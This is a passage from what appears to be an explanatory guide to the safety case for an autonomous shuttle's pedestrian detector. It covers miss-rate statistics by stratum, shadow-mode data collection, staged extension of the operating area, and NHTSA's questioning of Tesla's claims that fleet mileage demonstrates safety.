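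3. **Retest the stratum.** The detector misses 30 of 200 different people behind the fence, or 15%, with an interval from about 10% to 21%.
4. **Restrict or retrain.** The hospital could replace the mesh with a solid hoarding set further back from the road. The operator could keep the speed limit, or the developers could retrain the detector.
5. **Revise the claim.** The new text names the fence, its miss rate and the speed limit, and gives the date on which the fence comes down.

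With upper bounds used throughout, the headline miss rate rises only slightly, from 2.7% to about 3.1%. Adding the earlier allowances for labels and for use outside the conditions brings the total to 3.8%, still below the 4% limit. The claim about the average still holds, so an engineer who checked only that claim would have stopped investigating, even though someone walking out from behind the fence is in real danger.

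Retraining seems the most thorough remedy, but it requires the engineer to repeat the tests in every stratum, because a detector that has learned to find people behind mesh may have become worse on wet nights. The engineer also has to check for false alarms. A change that removes them can add misses, so NHTSA asks Tesla which trade-offs it observed when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. For a temporary fence, the speed limit is a better choice than retraining.

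If the saved data contain correct detections and the shuttle drove on anyway, the finding goes to the developers of the tracker or planner. The perception claim still stands, but the 4% limit may need to change because it was based on what the tracker and brakes can handle.

### Widening the area of use

The engineer needs winter recordings to extend the claim beyond 30 November, but the operator can't run the service in December without a valid claim. A person therefore drives while the detector runs in the background, with its output disconnected from the brakes (shadow mode). Labellers check the recordings, and the engineer extends the claim once the winter results are good enough.

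The same applies to every condition in which the shuttle is not allowed to run. A shuttle that stays in the depot during heavy rain records no data in heavy rain, so years of service would not fill that gap. Somebody has to schedule drives in the excluded conditions to collect the missing data.

It helps to change one thing at a time, so that the engineer can trace any rise in misses.

| Stage | What is new | Evidence needed beforehand |
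|---|---|---|
| 1 | Station to hospital in autumn | The original safety argument |
| 2 | The same route in winter, without snow | Labelled appearances from winter drives in shadow mode |
| 3 | The market square by day | Pedestrian counts and labelled appearances among the stalls |
| 4 | The market square after dark | The same, under the lighting of the stalls |

Evidence from the first route still applies at the third stage wherever people look the same to the camera. Suppose 70% of the appearances on the extended route fall under conditions the engineer has already measured, and the other 30% are among the market stalls. Subtracting the allowances of 0.7 points from the 4% limit leaves 3.3%. Misses under the known conditions account for at most 70% × 2.7%, or 1.9 points. The remaining 1.4 points allow a miss rate of up to 4.7% among the stalls. If the detector misses 13 of 500 different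 people there, the upper bound on its miss rate is 4.4% and the extension passes. With 20 misses, the bound is 6.1% and the extension fails.

In this calculation, good results at the hospital make up for worse ones at the market, which people at the market have no reason to accept. If the stalls have to meet the 3.3% limit on their own, the detector can miss at most eight of the 500.

Distance driven is a poor substitute for such a sample. In a post quoted by NHTSA, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". NHTSA asks whether that matches what the system has demonstrated in testing or in use. The miles would support Tesla's conclusion only if they included the rare scenario, somebody checked how the system handled it, and the cars still ran the same software. Similarly,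 a thousand uneventful trips to the hospital are no evidence that the system would detect a child between two market stalls.

Before each extension, the operator and the assessor should also agree on the results that would reverse it, such as two confirmed cases within a month of the detector missing someone throughout the last 25 metres. That threshold will be much harder to negotiate once the market traders rely on the shuttle.
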